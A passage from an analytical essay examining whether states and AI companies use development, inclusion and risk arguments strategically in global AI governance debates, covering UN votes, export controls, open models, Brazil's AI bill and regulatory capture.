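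The vote count only modestly supports that account. The UN's main bloc of developing countries has 134 members, so even if every yes vote came from the bloc, 55 members did not vote for the text. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the UN's figure of 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, lists the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. It also notes that the text includes a clause on human rights and leaves out military AI.

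Russia made no visible sacrifice in taking these positions. It builds no leading frontier models, so it lost nothing by demanding that others share theirs, and its resolution leaves out military AI, where limits would affect it most. The evidence that Russia used inclusion and development language strategically is therefore fairly strong on military AI. It is much weaker for the civilian resolution, because Russia faced no limit that the text could help it avoid.

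### China and export controls

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council in September of "digital hegemony" and said AI should not be a game for rich countries alone. China has a stake in that argument because American export controls restrict the chips it can buy. In the 2024 disarmament debate, its representative said that some countries defend export controls by saying they cover less than 1% of world trade. He replied that this 1% may be the cutting-edge equipment poorer countries most need, and that most refused licences involve developing countries.

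But China restricts exports too. In 2020 it added content recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. It has also limited exports of minerals used in chips. It therefore objects to other countries' controls, not to controls in general.

China looks more consistent on oversight than Russia. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment that also serves censorship. Fu told the Council that technology companies should accept public regulation. China did not join Russia in voting against either resolution on military AI. It has also offered an alternative to Western tests. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative in July for organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

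China's support for inclusion has limits as well. In 2024 it objected to rules written by a few countries, but the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between China and the United States alone. Such a deal makes sense because the two countries that run most frontier AI need a quick way to warn each other. Governments that set up small groups on frontier safety give the same reason.

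China spends resources on the training and cooperation it offers abroad, though these offers also win it customers and friends. Its development language probably reflects both a real policy and a wish to weaken export controls.

### The United States and the language of hope

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. TheNigeriaLawyer reports that he also welcomed the summits' name change from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact", accused UN forums of maintaining an atmosphere of fear, and said governments should replace it with hope. Nigeria's vice president made a similar remark about "paranoia" seven months later.

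Kratsios used the language of opportunity but did not hide his reasons. Klare reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) that when the United States switched its vote on military AI from yes to no in 2025, it explained that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Whatever the merits of its policy, a government that openly opposes international limits isn't making strategic use of anyone else's interests.

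According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, an American executive order of July 2025 aims to get other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models so that the United States stays dominant. The US administration therefore opposes common rules written at the UN while promoting its own rules through exports. A country that buys the whole package still gets governance from abroad, and has less say in it than it would at the UN.

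The United States also does badly on inclusion. The UN's scientific panel on AI is broadly representative and has no power over American companies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it when the General Assembly approved it in February, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

### Governments that buy surveillance systems

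Some governments that ask for AI in the name of development also buy it to watch their own citizens. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, estimated in 2023 that Nigeria had spent at least $2.7 billion over about ten years on surveillance technology, not all of it AI. This was more than any other African country in the study had spent. Uganda's police cameras raise the same concern.

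This is weaker evidence of strategic use than it may seem, because a government can sincerely want AI in clinics and also want it in police stations. Contracts alone don't show that the development argument was a cover. To show that, an investigator would need a case in which officials used the argument against a limit on surveillance, for example by telling legislators that a ban on live facial recognition would reduce investment in the country. Nigeria's government also put a risk-assessment scheme in its AI strategy, which it would hardly have done if its only aim were to avoid oversight.

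The contracts do matter for anyone designing a remedy. Digital sovereignty, which Russia's resolution supports, can protect a country from a foreign supplier, but it can also protect a government from outside criticism of how it uses cameras. An agreement that gives governments more control over technology could therefore leave their citizens with less control, unless it also gives courts or journalists some way to challenge how governments use it.

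### Open models and Brazil's AI bill

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the plainest company version of the argument at the Security Council meeting of December 2024. He argued that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, so the assistants have to represent all the world's cultures, languages and values. He said this requires the underlying models to be free and open, and to be trained jointly by data centres around the world. He also said that many governments could not accept a handful of companies controlling their citizens' "digital diet".

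Meta stood to gain if governments agreed. It had released its Llama models for free, and by LeCun's count people had downloaded them 650 million times. Free models hurt rivals that sell access to theirs. Rules against publishing powerful models would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI.

Meta spent heavily to train those models and gave them away, but it was less consistent about openness. In 2024, during a dispute over regulation in the European Union, it excluded users there from the licence for its newest Llama models that could read images. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. LeCun left the company later that year and has kept arguing for open models. He was probably sincere all along, and Meta had a commercial reason to be represented by a sincere advocate.

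LeCun also told the Council that models should be rigorously tested, but he said there was no evidence that current AI posed a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. That claim was disputed in 2024 and is wrong now that Mythos has found thousands of serious software flaws.

Brazil shows how a development argument can lead to an exemption that does little for development. While the Senate was debating an AI bill in 2024, the country's main industry confederation warned that the bill would hold back Brazilian technology, a reasonable concern for Brazilian manufacturers. Before passing the bill in December, the Senate removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. Opposition senators had pushed for this change, which mainly benefited large foreign platforms.

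The timing doesn't prove that the platforms arranged the exemption, and some senators said they feared censorship. But the timing does suggest also checking whether the exemption helps the people in whose name it was requested. A lighter process for small Brazilian software firms would have fitted the argument much better.

### The charge of regulatory capture

People who warn of universal risk can also benefit from those warnings. Regulatory capture happens when a rule or regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In October 2023, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting it. Two years later, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering".

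This kind of capture usually works through fixed costs. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in testing and paperwork. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half of all revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million. The big company might welcome a law that its small rivals can't survive. A developer in Nairobi would be among the first to close, so the capture would have the effect that critics from the Global South fear.

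Anthropic replies that the rules it supports exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If those duties cost $5 million, such a developer would spend at most 1% of its revenue on them, and a start-up below that threshold would pay nothing for them. Anthropic also says it has given up substantial income by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and that it would be foolish to harm start-ups because many of them are its customers.

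That is a good answer to the argument about fixed costs, but a company can also gain from regulation if officials rely on its experts to define danger, or if a rule restricts the downloadable models that compete with its own. Refusing Chinese customers also fits Anthropic's stated wish for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead", so it is not purely a sacrifice.

The companies' lobbying gives more reason for doubt. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators that the government should license powerful models. The next month *Time* magazine published a paper in which OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as high-risk by default. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risk. Anthropic asked for the same bill to be weakened, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

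This record could be read as hypocrisy, or as the ordinary behaviour of companies that want regulation but dislike particular drafts. It counts against the simplest theory of capture, since a company that wanted heavy rules to crush its rivals would be unlikely to lobby for lighter ones. It fits better with a company that wants credit for supporting oversight but wants as little oversight as possible. For the frontier companies, the hardest of the four questions is whether they would accept inclusion when it reduces their own control. They could show that they would by letting evaluators from Kenya or Brazil help decide which models are safe to release.

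Governments that warn about universal risk can fail the same tests. France called the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI and launched the Paris Call. But according to a UN account, it was one of nine countries that voted against a General Assembly text on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which 118 countries supported. France is one of the few countries with nuclear weapons. It may have had a reasonable objection to the wording, as Russia says it had in 2024, and a fair observer would have to examine both countries' objections.

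### Why a tactical motive doesn't make an argument false

A speaker's motive affects how strong their claim is as evidence. Suppose an official in London thinks there is a 40% chance that a proposed rule would seriously harm poor countries. An honest expert would object 90% of the time if the rule would cause such harm and 30% of the time if it would not. If that expert objects, the official should raise the estimate to about 67%, which is (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3).

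A lobbyist who would make the same objection in either case gives the official no information, so the estimate should stay at 40%. Many people mistakenly lower their estimate to zero when they discover that a claim is useful to the person making it.

They can also check the argument without trusting the people who make it. Malawi's dependence on tobacco was visible in its trade figures, regardless of who funded the growers' association. The Security Council has no permanent African member, even though saying so serves Russia's interests. And an AI model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if the company reporting it profits from safety rules.

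Accusing others of using inclusion and development language strategically can also be a tactic. A rich government that doesn't want to share power could answer the complaints Pakistan and South Africa made in September 2026 by pointing out that Russia and China say similar things. South Africa's complaints could then go unheard because of Russia's motives.

A better response is to give the objectors what they say they want, where it is reasonable, and keep the safeguard. For example, the tobacco treaty promised to help growers find other ways to earn a living, and the 2024 text on military AI included help for developing countries. Sincere critics gain something from such an offer, while those who object as a tactic have to find another excuse or vote no almost alone, as Russia did.
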